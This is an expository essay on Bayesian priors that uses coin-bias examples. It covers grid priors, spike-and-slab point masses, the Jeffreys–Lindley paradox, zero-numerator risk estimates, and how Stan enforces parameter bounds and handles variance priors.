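The most practical way to avoid zero probabilities is to replace the continuum with a finite list of values. Suppose θ can only be 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. An even prior gives each of these 1,001 values a probability of 1/1,001, and Bayes' theorem then needs no densities. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability that θ is 0.7 is about 0.0029, which is the density under the continuous flat prior, 2.9, multiplied by the spacing of 0.001. The posterior mean is 0.667, the same as under the flat prior.

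The grid prior assigns zero probability to every value between its points, such as 0.7005, and to whole intervals, such as the values strictly between 0.700 and 0.701. No amount of data can raise that interval's probability above zero. The prior's support is just the 1,001 grid points, so unlike the flat prior, it breaks the weaker form of Cromwell's rule almost everywhere.

Whether the gaps between grid points matter depends on the amount of data. With a bias near 0.7, the proportion of heads in 1,000 tosses typically misses the true value by about 0.014, or fourteen steps of the grid. It takes around 840,000 tosses to reduce the typical error to half a step. With fewer tosses, it is hard to distinguish a value between two grid points from the nearest grid point. Someone who expects more data can use a finer grid.

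As a general policy, Jaynes recommended doing the calculation on a finite set, and only then letting the number of members grow to see whether the answer approaches a limit. With n equally spaced biases, each has probability 1/n. As n grows, this probability approaches zero, the probability of an interval approaches its length, and the posterior approaches the usual beta distribution. On this approach, the flat prior is shorthand for a sequence of finite priors, none of which gives probability zero to a value on its own grid. Benci and colleagues also use finite sets to define probabilities on infinite sets, but their generalised limit keeps the infinitesimal differences that the ordinary limit removes.

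The policy also shows where the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox comes from. Suppose the two coins with independent flat priors both have biases on the same evenly spaced grid. The biases then have a positive probability of being equal, so learning that they are is ordinary evidence. Given that evidence, the chance that the first coin's bias is below 0.5 is about 1/2, however fine the grid. Now use a grid on which each value is 99% of the one above it, going down to a tiny bias, and weight each value by its distance from the next so that each coin's prior is still nearly flat. Values near 1 have larger weights because they are farther apart, so two independent draws are more likely to coincide there. Given that the biases are equal, the chance that the first is below 0.5 is now about 1/4, and it stays near 1/4 as the ratio between neighbouring values approaches 1.

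Both sequences of grids approach the same flat priors, and both follow Jaynes's instructions. They give different results because "equal" means "at the same grid point", and the two grids group nearby biases differently. The modeler still has to say how someone found out that the biases were equal, but starting from finite sets makes that information part of the model before anyone takes a limit.

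## Giving one exact value positive probability

The flat prior gives each exact value probability zero, which does little harm when estimating a coin's bias. It matters more when the hypothesis is a single exact value, such as "this coin always lands heads". Statisticians can handle such a hypothesis by giving that value a positive probability and leaving the rest of the prior continuous.

### General laws under a flat prior

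Suppose a coin lands heads n times in n tosses. With a flat prior, the posterior density is (n + 1)θⁿ. The probability that the next m tosses also land heads is the average of θᵐ over this posterior:

P(next m tosses all land heads) = (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

Setting m to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 12 heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 13/14, or about 0.93. The probability that the next 12 tosses all land heads is 0.52, and for the next 1,000 it is 0.013. This probability approaches zero as m grows, so a person who starts with the flat prior stays certain that tails will eventually come up, however many heads they have seen.

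Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024), in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*, show that every beta prior gives an endless run of heads probability zero. If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of m more heads in a row is θᵐ. As m grows, this shrinks to zero for every θ below 1 and stays at 1 if θ is exactly 1. The probability of an endless run of heads is therefore the posterior probability that θ = 1, which is zero under any prior without a point mass there.

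Many scientific claims have the same form as the claim that a coin always lands heads. One of Wagenmakers and Matzke's examples is that everyone with AIDS has been infected with HIV. A doctor with a flat prior on the proportion of AIDS patients who have HIV would be sure of eventually finding an exception, no matter how many patients had tested positive.

The philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918 that the problem also arises in finite populations. Suppose a population has N members, and each possible number of members with some property, from 0 to N, has the same prior probability. If the first s members examined all have the property, the probability that all N have it is (s + 1)/(N + 1). The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys noted that, by this formula, someone who has seen one in a thousand of England's feathered animals, all with beaks, should have a credence of about 1/1,000 that they all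 have beaks. He commented that this did not match his own state of belief "or anybody else's".

No prior probability is zero in Broad's version, where the law starts at 1/(N + 1). But that is still far too low for any practical amount of evidence to overcome, so replacing the continuum with a finite list of values doesn't solve this problem.

Augustus De Morgan had noticed the difficulty in 1847 and called the result "at variance with all our notions". He defended the calculation by treating its probabilities as minimum values. He thought people were more confident than these minimums because they also know from long experience that nature follows uniform laws. That seems right, but it gives them a reason not to use the flat prior.

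Jeffreys also compared Laplace's rule with the history of science. After m cases without an exception, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that the next m + 1 cases will also have none. If the rule were right, about half of generalisations would fail by the time the number of cases had slightly more than doubled. Jeffreys thought this was plainly false. Even "all swans are white", a favourite example of a failed generalisation, was probably first based on hundreds or thousands of swans and held for millions more before anyone reported the black swans of Australia.

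### A probability for the law itself

Broad's result led Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch to write a series of papers between 1919 and 1923. They proposed giving a general law a prior probability that doesn't depend on the size of the population. They also wrote Bayes' theorem in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. If a hypothesis allows many values of θ, the probability of the data under it is the likelihood averaged over its prior on θ.

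Suppose we give θ = 1 a probability of 1/2 and spread the other half evenly from 0 to 1. If θ = 1, a run of n heads is certain. Its probability under the flat part of the prior is 1/(n + 1), because every number of heads from 0 to n is equally probable. The Bayes factor in favour of θ = 1 is therefore n + 1, and the posterior probability that θ = 1 is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Twelve heads in a row raise the probability that the coin always lands heads from 0.5 to 0.93, and 100,000 heads raise it to 0.99999, but a single tail reduces it to zero.

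With the flat prior alone, (n + 1)/(n + 2) was the probability of heads on just the next toss. Wagenmakers and Matzke call the match a coincidence, and it generally disappears if the continuous part of the prior isn't flat.

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the result for other starting probabilities in a paper that the Cambridge Philosophical Society heard in December 1931. If the law's prior probability is k and the rest is flat, then after n confirming cases its probability is

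(n + 1)k ÷ (nk + 1)

This approaches 1 as n grows for any nonzero k, however small. Someone who starts with k at one in a million reaches even odds after about a million heads in a row.

One of Haldane's examples was the claim that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1, for which he thought there were "good, but inconclusive, reasons". Within weeks, Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a weight of about 2.01.

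Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit Wrinch and Jeffreys with the idea of giving a law its own probability, and Haldane with the first concrete prior that combined a point mass with a density. Haldane's main example was the plant *Primula sinensis*, which has twelve pairs of chromosomes of roughly equal size. Two randomly chosen genes lie on different chromosomes with probability 11/12. In that case the plant inherits them independently, and the cross-over rate, the proportion of offspring with new combinations of the two traits, is exactly 0.5. The genes lie on the same chromosome with probability 1/12, and for this case Haldane treated the rate as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

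Haldane then supposed that 160 of 400 seedlings were cross-overs. This result is nearly 390 times as probable if the genes share a chromosome, so the probability that the rate is exactly 0.5 falls from 0.92 to 0.028. He could set the size of the point mass by counting chromosomes instead of choosing it by convention.

Statisticians now call this kind of prior a spike and slab. The spike is the point mass, and the slab is the continuous distribution over the other values. Unlike the prior with small masses on all the fractions, a spike and slab puts a point mass on only one value, which someone has a reason to ask about.

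### Testing whether a coin is fair

In 1935, Jeffreys turned the idea into a general method for significance tests. He put half the prior probability on the exact value being tested (the point null hypothesis) and spread the other half over the alternatives. He later called this his main contribution to statistics.

A test of whether a coin is fair can put the spike at θ = 0.5 and use a flat slab. Seven heads in ten tosses have a probability of 120/1,024, or about 0.117, if the coin is fair, and 1/11, or about 0.091, under the slab. The resulting Bayes factor of 1.29 raises the probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to 0.56. The slab includes a bias of 0.7, which fits the data better than 0.5 does, but it also includes biases like 0.1 and 0.2, under which seven heads would be very unlikely.

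There is a way to get this Bayes factor without using a spike. Under the flat prior alone, the density at 0.5 is 1 before the tosses and 1320 × 0.5¹⁰, or 1.29, afterwards. Statisticians call the posterior density at the tested value divided by the prior density there the Savage–Dickey ratio. It equals the Bayes factor because of the density form of Bayes' rule:

posterior density at 0.5 ÷ prior density at 0.5 = P(data | θ = 0.5) ÷ P(data | slab)

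*baymedr* (2019), which describes software for clinical trials, explains the ratio using an interval that shrinks to a point. Under the flat prior, the probability that θ is between 0.49 and 0.51 rises from 0.02 to 0.0258, also a factor of 1.29. So we can use the flat prior to measure how strongly the data support exact fairness, even though exact fairness has probability zero both before and after we see the data.

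This puzzled Marin and Robert (2009) in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*. Since a density's height at a single point affects no probability, they set both the prior and posterior densities at the tested value to 100. The ratio became 1, although the Bayes factor was unchanged. The ratio equals the Bayes factor only if Bayes' rule holds at the tested point itself, not just at almost every point. For the coin, using continuous densities guarantees this.

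The problem is harder to avoid if there is a second unknown quantity. One of Jeffreys's 1935 tests asks whether two proportions are equal, such as two coins' probabilities of heads, θ₁ and θ₂. The test gives their common value a flat prior if they are equal, and gives them independent flat priors if they are not. Suppose each coin lands seven heads in ten tosses. The Bayes factor, calculated directly, is 2.14 in favour of equality. The Savage–Dickey ratio is also 2.14 for the difference θ₁ − θ₂ at 0, but it is 2.92 for the quotient θ₂/θ₁ at 1.

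This is another instance of the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The Savage–Dickey ratio equals the Bayes factor only if the prior for the common bias x matches the slab's conditional distribution given that the biases are equal. That conditional density is flat if equality is expressed as a difference of zero, and 2x if it is expressed as a quotient of one. So 2.92 is the right Bayes factor for someone whose prior density for the common bias is 2x. Jeffreys avoided the ambiguity by stating the prior for the common bias directly.

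The ratio also has practical limits. *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects in Additive Gaussian Process* (2026) notes that when a computer estimates the posterior from random draws, few draws may fall near the tested value, which makes the estimated density there unreliable. If the prior density is zero at that value, the posterior density is too, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. The Bayes factor can still exist, but the statistician has to calculate it another way.

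### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. A fair coin would give 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so this result is two standard deviations above average. The two-sided p-value, the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least this far from 5,000 in either direction, is about 0.046. At the usual 0.05 threshold, a researcher would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

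The Bayes factor, by contrast, favours a fair coin. The probability of exactly 5,100 heads is about 0.00108 if the coin is fair and 1/10,001 under the flat slab. The ratio is 10.8, which raises the probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to 0.92.

A bias of 0.51 fits the data best, making them about 7.4 times as probable as a fair coin does. But biases more than a few hundredths away from 0.51 make the data almost impossible. Averaging the likelihood over the slab gives the same result as putting only 1.25% of the slab's probability on biases that fit as well as 0.51 and the rest on biases that could never produce these data. The slab therefore makes the data 7.4 × 0.0125, or about 0.093, times as probable as a fair coin does. Equivalently, the data are about 1/0.093, or 10.8, times as probable under a fair coin as under the slab.

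If the result stays two standard deviations above half while the number of tosses grows, the range of biases that fit the data gets narrower. The slab gives this range less and less of its probability, so the Bayes factor increasingly favours a fair coin:

| Tosses | Heads | Bayes factor for a fair coin | Standard deviations from half at which the Bayes factor is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
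| 10,000 | 5,100 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 501,000 | 108 | 3.7 |

Jeffreys pointed out in the 1930s that the threshold should rise with the amount of data. Dennis Lindley, who named Cromwell's rule, presented the conflict with p-values as a paradox in 1957. *A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold in the last column for a large class of models. The square of this threshold is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, plus a constant that depends partly on the height of the slab at the tested value. For the coin with 10,000 tosses, the Bayes factor becomes evidence against fairness at about 5,148 heads, while the p-value drops below 0.05 at about 5,100.

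*The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) points out that there is no reason to expect the two methods to agree, because they calculate different quantities. The p-value depends only on how probable different results are if the coin is fair, while the Bayes factor also depends on how probable the observed result is under the alternatives. This explains why the two results don't contradict each other, but it doesn't settle whether to believe that the coin is fair.

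That depends heavily on the width of the slab. These are the results for the same 5,100 heads with flat slabs of different widths:

| Slab | Bayes factor for a fair coin | Posterior probability that the coin is fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

Given that the coin is unfair, the first three slabs lead to nearly identical posteriors for θ, centred on 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Someone who only wants to estimate the bias of an unfair coin can choose any of them, but the choice changes the Bayes factor tenfold. Gelman and Yao (2020) object in *Holes in Bayesian statistics* that Bayes factors in general depend strongly on features of the prior that barely affect the posterior.

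The effect can grow without limit when the parameter can be any real number. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) discusses how the posterior probability of a point null approaches 1 as the variance of the slab goes to infinity. Making the slab very wide to express ignorance therefore guarantees that the posterior will favor the null.

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, considers normally distributed data and a normal slab centred on the null, and calculates exactly how wide the slab must be for the Bayes factor to switch from favouring the alternative to favouring the null. Any result more than one standard error from the null has a single such "flip point". In one example, with 50 observations and a result two standard errors from zero, the Bayes factor for the null is 0.83 when the slab's standard deviation is 0.8 and 1.47 when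 it is 1.5. For the coin's 5,100 heads, the flip point is a standard deviation of about 0.035.

Lovric overstates the difference between the two analysts in this example when he describes them as reaching opposite conclusions. Their results, 0.83 and 1.47, are both close to 1, and neither should change anyone's mind much. His example with 5,000 observations and a p-value of 0.05 is more troubling, because the Bayes factor for the null ranges from 0.62 to 20.7 across slabs he considers defensible.

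Even so, a p-value of 0.046 can easily suggest much stronger evidence against a fair coin than the data provide. With a normal slab centred on 0.5, whatever its width, the 5,100 heads favour an unfair coin by at most about 2.2 to 1. Even if we choose the best-fitting bias after seeing the data, the factor is only 7.4. Berger and Sellke (1987) argued that p-values are very misleading about point nulls for this kind of reason, though they also called the choice of the slab's scale "particularly troubling".

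The slab's width has to come from what a person believes about unfair coins. Someone who thinks an unfair coin could have any bias should use the wide slab, and for them 5,100 heads are evidence of fairness. But if they expect unfair coins to be off by only a percentage point or two, they should use a narrow slab.

### Whether an exact value deserves a mass

After 5,100 heads, someone with only the flat prior has a credence of about 0.98 that the coin favours heads. If half the prior is instead a spike on exact fairness, that credence is only 0.08. The spike causes nearly all of this difference, so it matters whether there is any reason to include it.

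Gelman thinks there is usually no good reason to give an effect of exactly zero positive probability. In *I hate Bayes factors (when they’re used for null hypothesis significance testing)*, he writes that a null hypothesis of zero effect and zero systematic error is very rarely interesting, because he knows in advance that he could reject it with enough data. In social science, almost any two groups differ slightly on almost any measure, so a spike at zero gives a high probability to a hypothesis already known to be false.

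Physics has more convincing examples. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that an electron and a positron might have exactly the same mass, and that energy might be perfectly conserved. Haldane's cross-over rate of 0.5 also has a physical explanation. In these cases scientists have a reason to expect one exact value and no comparable reason to expect the values next to it, so a continuous prior leaves out some of what they know.

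Tests of general relativity are a current example, because physicists describe possible departures from the theory with parameters that are exactly zero if it is correct. In *Testing General Relativity with GWTC-4.0 through mixture models*, Chandra and Calderón Bustillo (2026) analysed gravitational waves from merging black holes and neutron stars. For one set of tests, they used the Savage–Dickey ratio to find how strongly each event favoured a deviation of exactly zero. They then compared a model with a flat prior on the fraction of events that obey the theory with the hypothesis that all of them do. Across three kinds of test, the Bayes factors in favour of every event obeying the theory were about 20, 10 and 15.

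Standard analyses, which make stronger assumptions about how deviations vary between events, give much larger Bayes factors. For one parameter, the Bayes factor was about 18 with the new method and 20,000 with a standard one. Chandra and Calderón Bustillo conclude from the data that more flexible models are needed. But some of the gap comes from the flat prior on the fraction. Under that prior, as with the coin that always lands heads, n events can't produce a Bayes factor above n + 1, even if each event is decisive on its own.

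Many defenders of point nulls don't claim that the nulls are exactly true. In a reply to Gelman's post, "E.J." argues that anyone who dislikes the spike can replace it with a very narrow normal distribution and still calculate a Bayes factor. For the coin, replacing exact fairness with a flat distribution from 0.499 to 0.501 only changes the Bayes factor after 5,100 heads from 10.8 to about 11.0. So the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox doesn't depend on a point having positive probability, as *Marginal liklihood and the Lindley paradox* (Yao, 2021) also notes.

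A spike at one exact value stops being a good approximation to a narrow range once there are enough data to distinguish values inside the range. Wijayatunga (2025), in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, attributes the paradox partly to researchers using a sharp null when they mean a small range of acceptable values. Suppose a casino would accept any bias between 0.499 and 0.501, and a coin's true bias is 0.5005. The spike is a good substitute for this range as long as the standard error is much larger than 0.001, which means far fewer than 250,000 tosses. After a billion tosses, the data would be overwhelming evidence against exact fairness, even though the coin is within the casino's limits. The casino should then use the range as its null hypothesis.

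Statisticians also use spikes to simplify regression models, which predict an outcome from many variables. The software described in *Package {BoomSpikeSlab}* (2025), for example, puts a point mass at zero on the coefficients, so that many of them are exactly zero in draws from the posterior. This helps in choosing which variables to keep, even if nobody believes that the others have no effect. Gelman disagrees here too, saying in *variable selection / spike-and-slab priors for regression coeffs* (2013) that he was happy with all the priors under discussion except the spike and slab.

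For coins, a spike is easier to justify at θ = 1 than at θ = 0.5. Two-headed coins exist, and they have a bias of exactly 1 without any fine adjustment. Nothing similar makes an ordinary coin exactly fair, since its two faces have different designs, and bending it makes exact fairness even less likely. A spike at 0.5 is best understood as an approximation to the claim that the coin is too close to fair for the difference to matter.

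A researcher can leave this choice to each reader. *Contact, conflict, or opportunity* (2026), a study of contact between social groups, points out that a model with only a continuous prior already gives the Savage–Dickey ratio, and therefore the same evidence about the null as a spike and slab. The continuous model's posterior also shows how to divide the remaining probability between positive and negative effects. If a researcher reports a ratio of 10.8 for the coin, each reader can multiply it by their own prior odds. A reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 for exact fairness ends with 0.92 for a fair coin, 0.08 for one that favours heads and 0.002 for one that favours tails. A reader who starts with 0.01 ends with about 0.1 for a fair coin.

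## How a bounded prior excludes impossible values

A bounded prior gives a whole range of values a probability of zero. Every prior for the coin's bias, θ, is bounded because θ can't be below 0 or above 1. Statisticians sometimes add narrower bounds, such as a limit of 0.6 for a bent coin. Bayes' rule handles both kinds of bound in the same way, but only the limits of 0 and 1 come from the meaning of θ.

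### Where the likelihood stops

If θ is the probability of heads, 1 − θ is the probability of tails. A θ of 1.3 would make the probability of tails −0.3, which is impossible. The model therefore assigns no probabilities to the data at θ = 1.3, so there is no likelihood at that value. The formula for the likelihood of seven heads and two tails, 36θ⁷(1 − θ)², still gives about 20.3 at θ = 1.3, because squaring removes the minus sign. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so this number is not a likelihood. A beta prior covers only values from 0 to 1 because the model is defined only for those values.

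The limit of 0.6 is different because the likelihood is still defined above it. A coin with a bias of 0.7 has a 0.27 probability of landing heads seven times in ten flips, even if the prior excludes that bias, and the likelihood for these data peaks at 0.7.

Cutting a distribution off at a limit is called truncation. To restrict a prior density to the range from a to b, set it to zero outside the range and divide it by the probability that the range had before the cut:

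truncated density at θ = original density at θ ÷ P(a ≤ θ ≤ b), if θ is between a and b, and 0 otherwise

Dividing the prior density by the prior probability of the allowed range makes the total area 1 again. For example, under a flat prior from 0 to 1, the range from 0.4 to 0.6 has probability 0.2, so the truncated density is 1/0.2 = 5 inside that range and 0 outside it.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the likelihood, so if the prior density is zero beyond a limit, the posterior density there is also zero, however large the likelihood is. The posterior becomes the prior for the next toss, and the density beyond the limit stays zero. A soft bound such as Beta(50,50) avoids this by giving values above 0.6 a probability of about 2%, which the likelihood can increase.

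Truncating before or after updating gives the same posterior. Without the limits, seven heads in ten tosses give a Beta(8,4) posterior, with a probability of 0.27 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 0.70 above 0.6. With the limits, the posterior is the same curve between 0.4 and 0.6, divided by 0.27. The probability above 0.6 falls from 0.70 to zero, so the posterior excludes the coin's true bias if it is above 0.6.

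### Zero and one

The endpoints 0 and 1 are possible values, since a coin can have two tails or two heads. One head rules out θ = 0, because a two-tailed coin can't land heads. With a flat prior, the posterior density after one head is 2θ, which is zero at θ = 0. This zero is also permanent, but it comes from the data and would arise even if the prior had a point mass at 0. Values near 0 remain possible. The probability that θ is below 0.01 is now 0.0001, and later tails could raise it.

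A density can also be infinite at an endpoint. For the coin, Jeffreys's general rule for choosing priors gives Beta(0.5, 0.5), whose density is 1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))). This is about 3.2 at θ = 0.01 and 32 at θ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as θ approaches 0. But the probability that θ is below 0.01 is only 0.064, and the probability that it is below 0.0001 is 0.0064. This probability shrinks to zero as the cutoff approaches 0, so the point θ = 0 still has probability zero.

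An infinite density does affect anyone who summarises the posterior by its highest point. *Posteriors with unbounded densities*, part of the manual for the Stan programming language, gives the example of nine successes in nine trials. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior is Beta(9.5, 0.5). Its density rises without limit as θ approaches 1, so it has no highest point, but its mean is exactly 0.95.

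Haldane's prior, named after the biologist who combined a point mass with a density, goes further. It is written Beta(0,0), and its density is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The area under this curve is about 2.3 between 0.001 and 0.01, and about the same between 0.0001 and 0.001. Each further tenfold step towards 0 adds about the same area, so the total is infinite and no scaling can make it 1. Statisticians call such a prior improper because it isn't a probability distribution, though multiplying it by a likelihood can produce one.

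With Haldane's prior, the area under the coin's posterior is finite only after at least one head and one tail. Seven heads and three tails give Beta(7,3), which has a mean of exactly 0.7. Seven heads and no tails give a posterior proportional to θ⁶/(1 − θ), which still has infinite area near 1. Adding one tail multiplies this by 1 − θ and leaves θ⁶, which has a finite area.

In *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, Kerman (2011) notes that Haldane's prior is the only symmetric beta prior whose posterior mean always equals the observed proportion. But he warns against approximating it with a proper prior like Beta(0.01,0.01), which puts almost all its probability next to the endpoints. Under that prior, a single tail raises the probability that θ is below 0.001 from about 0.47 to 0.93, a conclusion hardly anyone would draw from one toss.

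Kerman also shows that a flat prior has more influence than people expect when heads are rare. After one head in 40 tosses, the probability that θ is above the observed proportion of 1/40 is 0.73 with the flat prior, 0.57 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.37 with Haldane's. He proposes Beta(1/3,1/3), which gives 0.51 and stays close to a half for other results, as long as both heads and tails have come up.

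### No reactions in 167 patients

The prior matters even more when an event has never been observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction.

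With a flat prior, the posterior for the new agent's risk, θ, is Beta(1,168), which has a mean of 1/169, or about 0.006. The risk has a 95% probability of being below about 0.018. That limit nearly matches the "Rule of Three", a common shortcut that puts the upper limit at 3/n after n cases without an event.

The posterior density is highest at θ = 0, where it is 168, but the probability that the risk is exactly zero is 0. Even the probability that it is below 1 in 10,000 is only 1.7%.

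Winkler and colleagues object that the flat prior is unrealistic here. Before anyone has tried the new agent, the prior assigns a 50% probability that it harms more than half of patients. The posterior mean is about four times the old agent's risk, although the data provide no evidence that the new agent is worse. If 167 patients had received the old agent, there would have been about a 78% chance of no reactions.

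Their alternative starts from two judgements. The expected risk is 0.0015, the same as for the old agent, and there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.0075. The beta distribution that fits both is Beta(0.042,27.96), which carries about as much information as 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. These are the results for several priors:

| Prior | Posterior after no reactions in 167 patients | Mean risk | 95% upper limit |
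|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | Beta(1,168) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5,0.5) | Beta(0.5,167.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) | Beta(0.33,167.33) | 0.20% | 0.88% |
| Haldane, Beta(0,0) | improper | none | none |
| Informative, Beta(0.042,27.96) | Beta(0.042,194.96) | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The first four priors are all supposed to add little information, yet they disagree widely or give no answer.

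The informative prior also has a weakness. Its density is infinite at 0, and before any patient has tried the agent, it gives a probability of about 80% to risks below 1 in 10,000. A risk that low would make the new agent at least 15 times safer than the old one. A doctor could agree with both of the original judgements, still find this far too optimistic, and so need a different curve. But Winkler and colleagues also tried beta priors with the same mean and strengths equivalent to 1 to 5,000 patients. The upper limit never exceeded 0.4%, so the flat prior's 1.8% looks too high whichever of these priors is used.

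As with the coin that always lands heads, only a prior with a point mass, here at θ = 0, can make it probable that the agent never causes the reaction. With a mass of 0.5, the 167 patients raise the probability of zero risk to 0.994 if the rest of the prior is flat, but only to 0.52 if the rest is Beta(0.042, 27.96), because few or no reactions were already likely under that Beta distribution.

Treating a risk as exactly zero because nothing has happened yet can be a serious mistake. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-positive rate were exactly zero, as observed until then, she would certainly have had the disorder. But only about 1 baby in 250,000 has it, and with the Rule of Three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, the probability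 that Casey had it was about 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used a Beta(1,999) prior based on expert advice. This gave a posterior mean of 1 in 14,000 for the false-positive rate and a probability of about 5% that she had the disorder, so using the "cautious" upper limit had underestimated her probability of having it.

### How software enforces a bound

Most Bayesian software explores a posterior by drawing many values from it. Stan's sampler moves through the possible values in small steps, guided by the slope of the density. With a hard bound, a step may land outside the allowed range. The sampler could reject every such step, but this can waste a lot of computation.

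Instead, as Stan's *Constraint Transforms* explains, the software replaces the bounded parameter with one that can be any real number. For a coin's bias, it uses the log-odds with natural logarithms, known as the logit:

y = log(θ ÷ (1 − θ))

The sampler can move to any real value of y, and it converts each value back with θ = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which always lies between 0 and 1. For a coin limited to biases from 0.4 to 0.6, the conversion is θ = 0.4 + 0.2/(1 + e⁻ʸ), so θ stays below 0.6 for every value of y.

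The density has to change as well. Increasing y from 0 to 0.1 moves θ by about 0.025, but increasing it from 4 to 4.1 moves θ by only 0.0017. Equal intervals of y therefore cover different amounts of θ. To give each interval the right probability, we multiply by the rate at which θ changes with y, known as the Jacobian factor:

density of y = density of θ × θ(1 − θ)

With this factor, a flat prior on θ becomes a hump over y that peaks at y = 0. Without it, the software would use a flat prior on y, which is Haldane's improper prior (showing this is an exercise in the University of Helsinki's *Exercises III*). A programmer who forgets the factor therefore gives extreme biases far more weight than intended. *Implementing bounds*, a guide from the US oceans agency NOAA, shows how to catch the mistake by running the model without data, when the draws should follow the prior.

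The factor also removes the infinite densities at the endpoints. On the logit scale, every beta density is proportional to θᵅ(1 − θ)ᵝ, without the −1 in the exponents, so the Jeffreys prior becomes proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)), which approaches zero at both ends. The peak can move too. With a prior that is flat in θ and seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior peaks at θ = 0.7 on the original scale but at θ = 0.667 on the logit scale. Any interval of biases has the same probability on both scales.

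Stan truncates the prior automatically when the user declares a bound. It doesn't need to calculate P(a ≤ θ ≤ b), because the sampler only uses the density up to a constant factor. If the user declares a bound but no prior, the prior is flat over the allowed range, which is improper if the range is infinite.

Two problems remain when much of the posterior lies near a bound. Biases very close to 1 are spread over a long stretch of y, so the sampler has to travel far to cover them. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so θ rounds to 1 when y reaches about 37. Rounding to 0 happens only at much more extreme values of y. *LKJ prior throwing positivity exceptions*, a discussion on Stan's forum, gives the example of e⁻⁷⁴⁷, which rounds to 0. A parameter that must be positive can then equal zero and cause an error.

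Rounding can even hide an improper posterior. In *Simple Example of an Improper Posterior Without Warnings from Stan*, another forum discussion, a user multiplied a Beta(1,0.25) density by itself. The result is proportional to (1 − θ)^(−1.5), which has infinite area near θ = 1, so the sampler should have kept moving towards larger values of y forever. Some runs produced warnings, but others finished without any, with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.00. One of Stan's developers traced this to the slope of the density, which pushed the sampler upwards until y reached about 37. At that point θ rounded to 1, part of the calculation dropped out, and the slope reversed, which kept the sampler from moving higher.

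Partly because of such problems, Bob Carpenter, another Stan developer, recommends using hard bounds only where necessary (*gamma_log encountering negative inverse scale parameter*, 2016).

### Standard deviations near zero

A standard deviation can't be negative, so its prior has to stop at 0, just as a prior for θ has to stop at 0 and 1. But the data are much less informative about the standard deviation's endpoint than about θ's.

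Suppose a machine bends many coins, and σ is the standard deviation of the logits of their biases. This model is hierarchical because the coins' biases have a distribution whose own parameters are unknown. If σ is 0, every coin has the same bias. One head rules out θ = 0 for a single coin, but no set of results can rule out σ = 0, because even identical coins can land heads different numbers of times by chance.

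Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that a prior that looks harmless can make the posterior improper. A flat prior on log σ seems natural because σ must be positive, but its density on σ is proportional to 1/σ, which has infinite area near 0, like Haldane's prior. One head and one tail make the posterior proper under Haldane's prior. But the likelihood of σ stays above zero as σ approaches 0, so the posterior's area near 0 remains infinite no matter how much data is collected.

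Many statisticians used a proper prior for σ², the inverse-gamma distribution, with both parameters set to a small number such as 0.001. Gelman tested this on data from eight schools that had coached students for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which is scored from 200 to 800, with σ as the standard deviation of the coaching effects between schools. With a flat prior on σ, the posterior mostly covered values from 0 to 20 points. The inverse-gamma prior has a sharp peak at about 0.045 points and pulled the posterior towards zero. Changing the 0.001 to another small number changes the answer, so the prior is more informative than it looks. Gelman recommended starting with a flat prior on σ, or, with fewer than about five groups, using a prior with a broad peak at zero and a long tail.

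People who want a single estimate of σ and use the value with the highest likelihood face a different problem. In *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* (2012), Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues simulated datasets of ten groups with a true σ of 0.5 and one measurement per group with a standard error of 1. The estimate was exactly zero in 37% of the datasets. Anyone who accepts that estimate will treat the groups as identical and understate the uncertainty about them. An earlier study of American voters also produced an estimate of zero for one election. Chung and colleagues saw no reason to believe what this implied, that a few characteristics of each state perfectly predicted how strongly income was related to voting there.

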